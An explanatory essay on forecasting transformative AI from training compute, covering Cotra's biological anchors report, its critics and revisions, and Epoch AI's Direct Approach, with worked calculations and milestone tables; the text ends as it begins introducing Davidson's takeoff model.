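# Forecasting transformative AI from the growth of training compute: how much confidence is justified?

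## What is the argument from computing power to a date?

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many forecasts of its arrival start from computing power. The forecaster measures how much computation developers use to train their largest models, projects its growth, and finds the year in which it reaches an estimate of what transformative AI would need. The best-known forecast is the "biological anchors" report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy. It used the human brain as a guide to how much computation would be needed. Later forecasters have replaced many of the report's parts but kept its basic reasoning.

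### Counting compute

AI models learn by trial and error. A model starts with random internal numbers and makes a guess. The training program compares the guess with the right answer, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats the cycle many millions of times. Each arithmetic step in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run publicly known by mid-2026, that of xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

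Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10²⁷ FLOP is three orders of magnitude more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The difference in orders of magnitude is the difference between the numbers' base-10 logarithms, which are 27 for 10²⁷ and about 26.7 for 5 × 10²⁶. Growth rates can be converted the same way. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

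A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. Its loss is its average error at this task, calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token and averaging the results. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. A lower loss means better prediction, but it measures usefulness only indirectly.

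Developers also find better methods and better data, so reaching a given ability takes less compute each year. Effective compute includes this gain. Suppose the methods of 2027 need half the compute that the methods of 2026 needed for the same result. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027 then counts as 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, with 2026 as the reference year. This definition depends on how ability is measured, because the measure determines what counts as "the same result". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model uses effective compute, acknowledged this in August 2026 and added that the idea of training compute as one number that determines ability "seems increasingly fraught".

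Forecasters rarely name a single year. They spread probability over many years. The median is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of happening, and the 10th percentile is the date by which they give it a 10% chance. For example, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gives a 60% chance that by January 2030 AI will be more valuable for coding at a leading AI company than all of the company's human software engineers, and an 80% chance by January 2035. January 2030 is therefore his 60th percentile, and his median is somewhat earlier. The remaining 20% covers later dates and the possibility that it never happens.

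### What would count as arrival

To date the arrival of AI "comparable to the Industrial Revolution", Cotra defines the comparison by economic growth. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, an interview about her report, she counts AI as transformative if it could speed up growth tenfold, because growth rose from roughly 0.1% a year before the Industrial Revolution to roughly 1% after it. This is a demanding test, since the world economy now grows by 2 to 3% a year and would have to grow by 20 to 30%. At 20%, output doubles in under four years.

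Other forecasts are about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In January 2026 Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that the commentator Dean Ball had claimed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already met that definition, and that she and others disagreed. A forecast of when an event will happen is not very useful if informed people cannot agree whether it has already happened.

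Narrower milestones are therefore appealing. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. For the full automation of cognitive work, the same group uses Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, bases her milestones on what would happen if people were removed from a field of work. If all humans were removed from farming, for example, output would fall to zero, however many tractors remained. A field reaches "adequacy" when machines alone could make any progress, "parity" when losing the AI would slow the work more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed it up.

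The dates for these milestones are far apart. Those in the table come from the AI Futures Project's update, a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and a forecast made in spring 2026 by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who also gives Cotra's medians.

| Milestone | Test | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its AI | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project: mid 2028 |
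| Parity in AI research | Losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people | Cotra: early 2030; Greenblatt: early 2031 |
| Parity in AI production | The same, for the chips, factories and power plants behind AI | Cotra: mid 2032; Greenblatt, who adds the ability to win wars: late 2034 |
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Surveyed researchers: 2047 |
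| Full automation of labour | For any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply | Surveyed researchers: 2116 |

The two survey rows are the strangest, because their medians differ by 69 years even though a machine that does every task better than a worker would seem to do every occupation better too. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out this gap in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their review for the research organisation RAND. Some of the gap is presumably confusion, and some may come from respondents who took "automation" to mean adoption. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability from its deployment and from measurable change in society. They note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

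In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), Greenblatt warns against subtracting one median date from another to get the expected wait between two events. His medians for parity in AI research and for TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, but if parity comes before 2035 he expects a wait of only about 1.75 years. The main reason is that delays have long tails. Suppose that two successive steps each take 1, 2 or 9 years, with equal probability and independently. The median for each step is 2 years, but the median of the nine equally likely totals is 10 years, because a long delay at either step makes the total long. Subtracting the first step's median from the median total would give 8 years for the second step, instead of its actual median of 2.

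### The four premises

With a milestone fixed, the argument runs as follows.

1. The compute that developers put into training will keep growing.
2. More compute lowers a model's loss, and with lower loss comes greater ability.
3. Some amount of effective compute that developers can reach is enough for the milestone.
4. Systems that able will transform the economy.

Forecasting the Automated Coder requires only the first three, but forecasting transformative AI by Cotra's test also requires the fourth, at least in the weak form that such systems could transform the economy if businesses used them wherever doing so was profitable.

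The second premise combines two claims. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating loss to model size, data and compute, are evidence about the first. The second, that lower loss brings greater ability, needs separate evidence. The third premise states the compute requirement, on which the date depends. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a 2021 summary for lay readers of Cotra's report, Holden Karnofsky describes the date as the point where the falling cost of a sufficient training run meets the rising amount that AI developers can spend.

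### The basic calculation

If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the date is a matter of division:

Years to arrival = (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ E) / g

Here R is the compute requirement, E is today's effective compute, and g is yearly growth in orders of magnitude. R and E must be based on the methods of the same year.

The numbers in this example are chosen for easy arithmetic. If E is 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026 and R is 10³³ FLOP, the gap is 33 − 27 = 6 orders of magnitude. If training compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and better methods halve the compute needed each year, which adds another 0.3, then g is 1. At that rate, arrival is six years away, at the end of 2032.

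If the requirement is really 10³⁶ FLOP, a thousand times higher than assumed, the date moves three years later, to the end of 2035. Because growth is fast, a huge error in FLOP becomes a modest error in years, so forecasters who admit they are very unsure of the requirement can still publish dates that look fairly precise. An error in the growth rate matters more because it stretches the whole interval. At half the rate, the original six years become twelve. If growth holds for three years and then halves, the six years become nine.

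Models used in practice let the growth rate g vary. In the AI Futures Project's model, g changes with the supply of chips and researchers and with the share of AI research done by AI, so progress can speed up as the milestone approaches. The predicted date is still when accumulated growth reaches an estimated requirement.

### Why computing power became the yardstick

Compute has an advantage over the number of researchers or good ideas as a basis for forecasting AI, because outsiders can estimate it. A hundred thousand chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and kept busy 40% of the time, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days. Outsiders can find evidence of each input in purchases, electricity use or published specifications. Compute has also grown steadily enough to extrapolate, and because it has a price, a forecaster can check a projected trend against budgets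 and factory output. In its guide to Cotra's report, Epoch AI says that treating compute as the key bottleneck is attractive because it replaces the vague question of when transformative AI will arrive with a concrete quantity.

The usual argument that computing power is a relevant measure of AI progress is historical. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods that built in human knowledge, because computation kept getting exponentially cheaper while researchers planned as if it were fixed. The program that beat the chess champion Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Some 20 years later, search also succeeded in Go, this time combined with learning from self-play. In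 speech recognition, statistical methods that did far more computation began in the 1970s to beat methods that relied on hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Computer vision later made a similar shift.

These cases support a loose version of the second premise, because methods that could use more computation kept improving. They don't support the third. Even in chess, where programs could be measured against a champion, nobody could have predicted from the trend in programs alone how much search would be enough to beat Kasparov. They would also have needed evidence of how playing strength rose with search.

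It is also unclear whether Sutton's lesson favours the systems whose compute forecasters now extrapolate. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called it an open question whether large language models are an instance of the lesson. They use massive computation, but they also take in a great deal of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them. Patel replied that such learning might be built on language models. Progress since then has given no sign of a dead end. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the arrival of models trained to reason at length. But if Sutton is right about what will supersede language models, their compute requirement may be the wrong number to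 estimate.

### In what sense the argument is a bet

The four premises are empirical claims that neither logic nor physics guarantees. Someone who acts on the resulting date is relying on all four being true.

The first two are supported by past evidence. Training compute has grown for years, and larger runs have produced lower loss and better models. Either trend could still slow or stop. Greenblatt, whose predicted dates are early by most standards, expects compute growth to start slowing within about three years as chip production or investment reaches its limits.

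The third premise has no such record. No one has yet observed a system cross the threshold for transformative AI, so every estimate of the compute required comes from an analogy or an extrapolation. Sarma and colleagues write that the step from brain-equivalent compute to AGI is "assumed rather than demonstrated". Karnofsky notes that the argument also assumes computing power is the bottleneck, and that this could be wrong in either direction. Developers might be able to afford the required compute and still find no way to give a model enormous numbers of tries at a task like scientific research. Or someone might find a much more efficient method, in which case the estimated requirement would be too high and the forecast date too late.

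The fourth premise is also untested at the scale it needs, and early evidence on the link between ability and economic effect is mixed. The December 2025 model GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* found in 2026 that the economic effects of AI remained muted. This is partly because such a benchmark leaves out much of what a job involves, and it may also be because economic effects take time to appear. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. Sarma and colleagues cite this precedent but note that it is a weak guide, since software spreads much faster than electric motors did. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months.

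Even moderate doubts about each premise add up. Suppose a forecaster gives the first two premises a 90% chance each of holding over the period in question and the last two 70% each, with every figure conditional on the premises before it. The chance that all four hold is then about 40%. This is the probability of reaching transformative AI by this route. The overall probability may be higher, because other routes may remain open if a premise fails, and the forecaster has to add the chance of reaching it by those routes.

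## How did the biological anchors report arrive at the 2050s?

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when an AI developer could first afford the computation to train a transformative model. She first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, which is the requirement R in the basic calculation. She then projected how much computation a developer could afford in each later year.

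No one had trained such a model, so for the first stage Cotra turned to the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. It is not obvious which biological quantity to use. All the animal brains in evolutionary history performed about 17 orders of magnitude more computation than one human brain does while growing up. She therefore set out six hypotheses, each tied to a biological quantity that she called an anchor, and gave each a probability.

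### How much a brain computes

A figure for the brain in FLOP is an estimate of what a computer would need to do the same work, since the brain itself does not do floating-point arithmetic. Cotra adapted her estimate from a report by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. Converting this to FLOP requires a judgment about how many FLOP one signal is worth. Cotra's central estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

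She assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times more, 10¹⁶, because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. One of her advisers, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, had compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the human versions typically used 10 to 1,000 times more energy.

She measures the model's computation in FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model needs to take in as much data as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person performs a thousand times more FLOP per clock second than it would at human speed, but the same number per subjective second.

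### Brain-sized neural networks

Cotra put 65% of her probability on three anchors that take only the size of the model from biology. For the amount of training, she relied on theory and on experience with existing neural networks. Her formula is:

Training compute = F × H × N

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, and N is the number of training examples. H is the effective horizon, roughly the subjective time the model must run to determine whether a small change has made it better or worse. H is about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but it could be months for a model that is learning to run a company.

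The number of examples, N, depends on P, the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Cotra estimated N at about 1,700 × P^0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

The medium-horizon anchor, to which she gave the most weight, works out as follows.

1. F is 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second.
2. Cotra expected a network to perform about 30 FLOP per parameter per second. Dividing F by 30 gives a P of about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses.
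3. P^0.8 is then about 3.8 × 10¹¹, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples.
4. Medium horizons run from 17 minutes to 12 days. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds.
5. The product is 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

Cotra's own median is about 3 × 10³⁴, some seven times lower than the figure in this example, presumably because she combined whole probability distributions rather than single values. During training, the model would go through some 660 billion years of subjective experience. By comparison, a person would take about 3,000 years to read the text used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020.

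The short-horizon anchor covers horizons from one second to 17 minutes, and the long-horizon anchor covers 12 days to 32 years. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for a long horizon starts with how slowly neural networks learn. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of the video game StarCraft, while a human professional needs a few years of practice. A model that transformed the economy would have to pick up new skills about as quickly as people do, and Cotra doubted that researchers could hand-write a learning procedure that efficient. They might have to train a model to be a good learner, as evolution did with animals. In evolution, each test of whether one animal learned better than another took something like a generation, so each training example might last months or years.

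She also gave reasons why shorter horizons might be enough. People can reward an action now because they know it will help later, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. Long chains of thought consist of short steps, which a model could learn separately. Skill at short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes, yet it beat strong players in matches that take around twenty.

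### The other anchors

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, or about a billion seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because existing models needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3's training text, for example, amounted to about 100 human lifetimes of reading.

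She then adjusted for the fact that no company had yet built transformative AI. If 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train AlphaStar, had been enough, some company would probably have built it already. She therefore ruled out requirements below that level and reduced the probability of those between it and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions for higher requirements. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

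The genome anchor combines brain-sized computation and long horizons with a much smaller number of parameters, 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. It assumes that researchers might do as evolution did and search among compact genomes that each grow into a large brain. Cotra was sceptical, and she tested the idea on mice, whose genome is about as large as ours. If the genome anchor were right, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game in about an hour would have cost a few million dollars, but researchers had tried to build such models and failed. By the neural network formula, the same model would have cost about $200 million, which would explain why no one had one.

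For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Tiny animals dominate the total because there are so many of them. She assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time over about 10¹⁶ seconds, and that each performed 10⁴ FLOP per second, as a nematode worm does. Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
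|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one brain up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Size of the brain | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Size of the brain and of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Size of the brain | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Size of the brain and, loosely, the length of a generation | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation of all brains in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
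| None of these | The requirement is higher still | – | 10% |

The three anchors with the lowest medians in the table hold 35% of the probability, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30% brings the total to 50%. The overall median requirement is therefore roughly 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

### From a requirement to a date

To find when such a run would become affordable, Cotra projected three trends, which Epoch AI describes in its guide to the report. She expected spending on the largest training run to climb quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, until one run cost 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She based this limit on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

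A simplified calculation for 2050 shows how the trends combine. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The price halves 12 times in thirty years, so in 2050 a dollar buys about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the largest economy is then worth $40 trillion, the spending limit is $400 billion, which buys 1.6 × 10³² FLOP. If better methods halve the compute required every three years, they cut it by a factor of about 1,000 over the same period. A training run at the spending limit is therefore equivalent to about 1.7 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods.

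This is somewhat more than the medium-horizon median. The chance that it is enough is roughly the 35% on the lower anchors plus a little more than half of the 30% on the medium-horizon anchor, or just over 50%. Cotra's full calculation, in which every anchor covers many orders of magnitude, gives 47% by 2050. Repeating the calculation for each year gives a rising curve, and the rise from one year to the next is the probability that transformative AI arrives in that year. The curve passes 8% by 2030 and reaches 78% by 2100. Its median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The curve could never exceed 90%, because she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it required more compute than the evolution anchor.

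By the same figures, the imagined training run of 2050 uses about 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than AlphaStar's, which cost about $1 million. Higher spending accounts for 5.6 of these orders of magnitude, cheaper hardware for 3.6 and better methods for 3. By 2050 spending has hit its limit, so only hardware and methods still drive growth. Each further order of magnitude then takes about four and a half years, which is why the anchors that require the most compute put so much probability late in the century.

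### Whether the brain is a guide at all

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, is the best-known attack on the report. It places the report in a line of failed forecasts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and predicted that by about 2010 supercomputers would match it and strong AI would follow. Strong AI did not follow when the supercomputers arrived in 2008. Moravec knew how fast hardware was improving, but not how fast knowledge of AI was growing or how much hardware a given level of knowledge would require.

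Yudkowsky mainly argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can learn nothing about one from the total for the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this would be absurd because they know that chips and neurons use energy differently. They know much less about how a brain uses computation, so comparing amounts of computation looks more reasonable than it is.

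Yudkowsky's objection is strong against the lifetime and evolution anchors, which do equate a total amount of biological computation with the total needed for training. It is weaker against the neural network anchors, which take only the model's size from the brain and estimate the amount of data from how existing networks behave. But Cotra had no measurements to show that a transformative model must be about as large as a brain, so his objection still applies to that assumption.

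Yudkowsky wrote his essay as a dialogue, and an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy makes the best reply in it. The spokesman says that even if developers find a method that needs less compute, the estimate is still a soft upper bound, because they could fall back on the compute-heavy one. Yudkowsky answered that the compute-heavy method might not work at all. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to brain size, would stop improving "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level", at about what one would expect of a GPT-4. Developers have since taken models of the same family far past that point, partly by adding reinforcement learning and long reasoning. His guess about the unaltered design was therefore never cleanly tested, but it has not held up as a reason to expect the method to fail.

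The spokesman then objects that if the route might fail, the estimate could be too low, so Yudkowsky cannot also say that it is predictably too high. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this and separates his claim that the method provides very little information about dates from his claim that 2050 seems too late given his own picture of AI.

He argues for earlier dates because knowledge accumulates. In 1960, rerunning evolution might have been the least compute-intensive way to create a mind on an unlimited computer. The discovery of gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks, brought the computation required about ten orders of magnitude closer to that of running a single brain. Further discoveries should reduce the requirement more, and developers have a strong incentive to look for them.

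Cotra's model included better methods, but Yudkowsky doubted that a steady halving of the computing power needed could represent them. If it could, he argued, the methods of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of a decade later. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train deep networks, and more computing power would not have made up for that. Cotra had distinguished steady improvement from breakthroughs that make an impossible training run feasible, but breakthroughs are much harder to represent with a curve.

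Scott Alexander revisited the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He found that no shift of the size Yudkowsky expected had occurred and that progress had stayed fairly smooth and measurable. But he judged that Yudkowsky had still been right about the direction, because the existing approach succeeded sooner than Cotra had forecast.

Yudkowsky also cited a rule he credits to the writer Charles Platt, that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. The 2020 report's median of 2050 fits this rule, though Cotra's later forecasts do not. The fit is a reason to check whether a forecaster has tuned the inputs, consciously or not, but it does not show which input is wrong.

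### Whether the weights are arbitrary

Cotra wrote that her weights depend on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". She gave an 80% chance that the compute estimated by the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, and said she could understand someone putting it nearer to one third. She gave a 10% chance that every anchor is too low and thought 25% equally defensible, but could not see how anyone would defend 50%.

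How much this matters depends on which weights change. Alexander reports that dropping every anchor except the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely moves the forecast, because the extremes cancel out. He could not tell whether this was good design or luck. But someone who was sure that long horizons were necessary would get a median compute requirement 3.5 orders of magnitude higher. At four and a half years per order of magnitude, that puts the date about 16 years later.

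A small change of assumption can shift the horizon itself that much. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed share of the training examples goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder goes to tasks ten times longer, and so on up to tasks of 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. No one knew the right share, so the objection holds, but it applies mainly to how the report treats the horizon. The more exotic anchors have little effect on the median.

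The blogger Nostalgebraist similarly complained that the model, for all its complexity, amounts to assuming that Moore's law continues, meaning that chips keep getting cheaper at the historical rate. This is an exaggeration for the period up to 2050, because cheaper hardware supplies less than a third of the growth until then, though it supplies more than half afterward.

The more general point, that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses, has held up better. Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and spent less time on them than on any other main component. She relied mostly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative task. Alexander considers this the report's main error, because methods for leading models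 improved much faster.

### Bounding the date

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy, defended the report in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* while conceding most of its critics' points. He agreed that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error on very long tasks. He also agreed that computing power is probably not the only obstacle, since some tasks may be impossible to learn by trial and error however much computation developers buy.

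Karnofsky contrasted the report with climate models, which try to include every major factor and predict a particular temperature. Cotra's method leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, so it cannot identify the most likely year, but it can show which probabilities would be hard to defend. She projects that by 2060 developers could afford nearly any training run that anyone has thought necessary for transformative AI, and they would have had 40 years to solve their other problems. Karnofsky would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then.

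| By | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

This reply to the objection that compute alone is not sufficient relies on a further assumption that once computing power is plentiful, money and time will remove the remaining obstacles. The assumption is plausible, since plentiful computing power makes it easier to try new methods, but nothing in the biology supports it. The width of Karnofsky's ranges also comes mostly from his judgement rather than from the anchors.

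An affordable brute-force route is a reason not to expect a very late date, but it doesn't rule out an early one, because a cheaper route could appear at any time. Karnofsky's upper limit of 50% for 2036, which now looks like the weakest number in the table, rested instead on the argument that too many uncertain developments would have to happen within 15 years.

Cotra had similar caveats. According to Epoch AI, she thought her model overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because it left out bottlenecks such as regulation, and understated it in the long term, because researchers would find routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020. Her caveat about the near term has held up poorly, since she soon moved a great deal of probability to earlier dates.

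### Cotra's revisions

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had given a 15% chance by 2036. Her odds for 2036 therefore rose from about 0.18 to 1 to about 0.54 to 1, which means she treated what she had learned as about three times as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2036 as if it was not.

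Her most important reason was that she now thought a transformative model could be less capable than the one she had pictured in 2020, which could do nearly everything a remote worker does, above all scientific research. She thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science.

The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. A model that speeds up AI research does not have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person, because it can learn from the huge amount of existing code and often find out within minutes whether a program works. In the terms of the original report, Cotra was moving weight from the anchors that require more training compute to those that require less. She had seen little evidence that models were becoming efficient learners of complex new skills, but she had become less convinced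 that they needed to be.

She had other reasons to expect an earlier date. She had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. While spending was still rising, effective compute in her model grew by about 0.37 orders of magnitude a year, so this correction alone moved her forecast a little under three years earlier. Progress on some benchmarks had also been faster than forecasters expected, and money from profitable AI products could speed up research on chips and methods. The researcher Tom Davidson later included this feedback in an extended version of her model. She also considered reasons to expect a later date, including possible regulation and the size of the investment still required.

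By 2026 Cotra was forecasting narrower milestones, with medians of early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid 2032 for parity in AI production. These dates do not directly replace 2052, because neither milestone is the tenfold acceleration of growth by which she defined transformative AI in 2020. But by 2022, when her median was 2040, she regarded automated AI research as sufficient for transformative AI, and her 2026 median for parity in AI research was about ten years earlier than that.

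## How do later models decide how much compute is enough?

Since 2023, forecasters have tried to rely less on comparisons with the brain and to estimate the compute requirement from AI systems themselves: how closely their text resembles human text, how much work they can take over, or how much they speed up programmers. Each method replaces some of Cotra's guesses with data but still needs at least one number that no one has measured, and that number usually has the largest effect on the forecast date.

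### Text that passes for human

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, set out Epoch AI's "Direct Approach". They assume that if a model can write long, original texts that an expert cannot tell from human work, it is at least as competent as the people it imitates. A model could also be competent without imitating people, just as a program can play Go very well without playing like a person. The compute needed for perfect imitation is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed for competence.

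The calculation starts from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

Loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that remains however large the model becomes, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other two terms add up to the excess loss, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of real human text.

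The excess loss determines how many tokens a judge needs to tell a model's text from a human's. An ideal judge would know both sets of probabilities, start at even odds and read until 90% sure, which means odds of 9 to 1. On average, each token adds the excess loss to the natural logarithm of the odds. The logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so with an excess loss of 0.01 the ideal judge needs about 220 tokens. Human judges miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the ideal judge's figure by a "slowdown factor". If the factor is 53, a human needs about 11,700 tokens.

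To get a compute requirement, the forecaster runs this reasoning backwards. A simplified version with Epoch AI's central values goes as follows.

1. The model's text must fool a human expert for about 21,000 tokens, the length of nearly four average scientific papers.
2. Dividing by the slowdown factor of 53 gives about 400 tokens for an ideal judge.
3. The excess loss can then be no more than 2.2 / 400, or 0.0055.
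4. By the scaling law, the cheapest way to get there is a model with about 9 × 10¹⁴ parameters and 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens of text.
5. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which makes roughly 10³⁴ FLOP.

This estimate is close to Cotra's median of about 3 × 10³⁴, although it doesn't rely on estimates of the brain's computation. But the agreement means little because the result is sensitive to the first two steps. Under this scaling law, fooling a judge for ten times as long takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute. Epoch AI's 80% range for the required length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which alone spreads the compute requirement from about 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors are about as far apart as the ends of that compute range.

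The constants in the scaling law come from experiments. The required length and the slowdown factor, which affect the forecast date most, come from polls of Epoch AI's staff. Barnett and Besiroglu accept that these two values are guesses but argue that experiments could narrow them, which is harder to do with biological anchors. Volunteers could read a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person had written it. Comparing them with an ideal judge would measure the slowdown factor. Researchers could also apply the method to chess or Go and compare its estimate with the compute it actually took to master those games. Barnett and Besiroglu had not run any of these tests when they published.

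*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) objected that the paper did not make clear enough what it was forecasting. The method yields an upper bound on compute only if scaling laws continue to hold, and it does not predict when models will become transformative. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, an essay introducing the approach, likewise says that the result bounds how hard the problem is and implies nothing about how developers will solve it.

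In July 2023 Epoch AI adjusted its interactive model to allow for this. It moved every estimate closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time, by multiplying the distance in orders of magnitude by 5/7. A requirement of 10³⁴ becomes about 10³¹·⁴. The adjustment is in the right direction, but the choice of 5/7 is another judgement, and in this example it lowers the requirement by more than two and a half orders of magnitude.

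The interactive model combines the compute requirement with trends in spending, hardware and methods. It gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. The first version, from May 2023, had a median of 2036. Epoch AI then lowered the requirement and raised its range for yearly growth in spending from 34–91% to 146–246%. It presents the output as what extrapolation implies, not as its staff's overall view.

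Many forecasters would not accept that implication. When researchers put superforecasters' predictions of inputs into the model, it gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. The gap suggests that they doubted the premise that enough compute brings transformative AI, and better estimates of hardware prices would not resolve that doubt.

The bound may also not be an upper one. A paper reporting an invented experiment can read just like one reporting a real experiment. Barnett and Besiroglu allow their judge unlimited time and tools, which would expose the invention, but the scaling law only measures how well a model predicts text. The law also comes from internet text, not scientific work, and step 4 assumes that developers can find two quintillion suitable tokens.

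### The gap between some automation and full automation

The Direct Approach treats the arrival of transformative AI as a single threshold. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model tracks the period before AI reaches that threshold, because AI that can do a fifth of the world's work would already change how fast AI improves.

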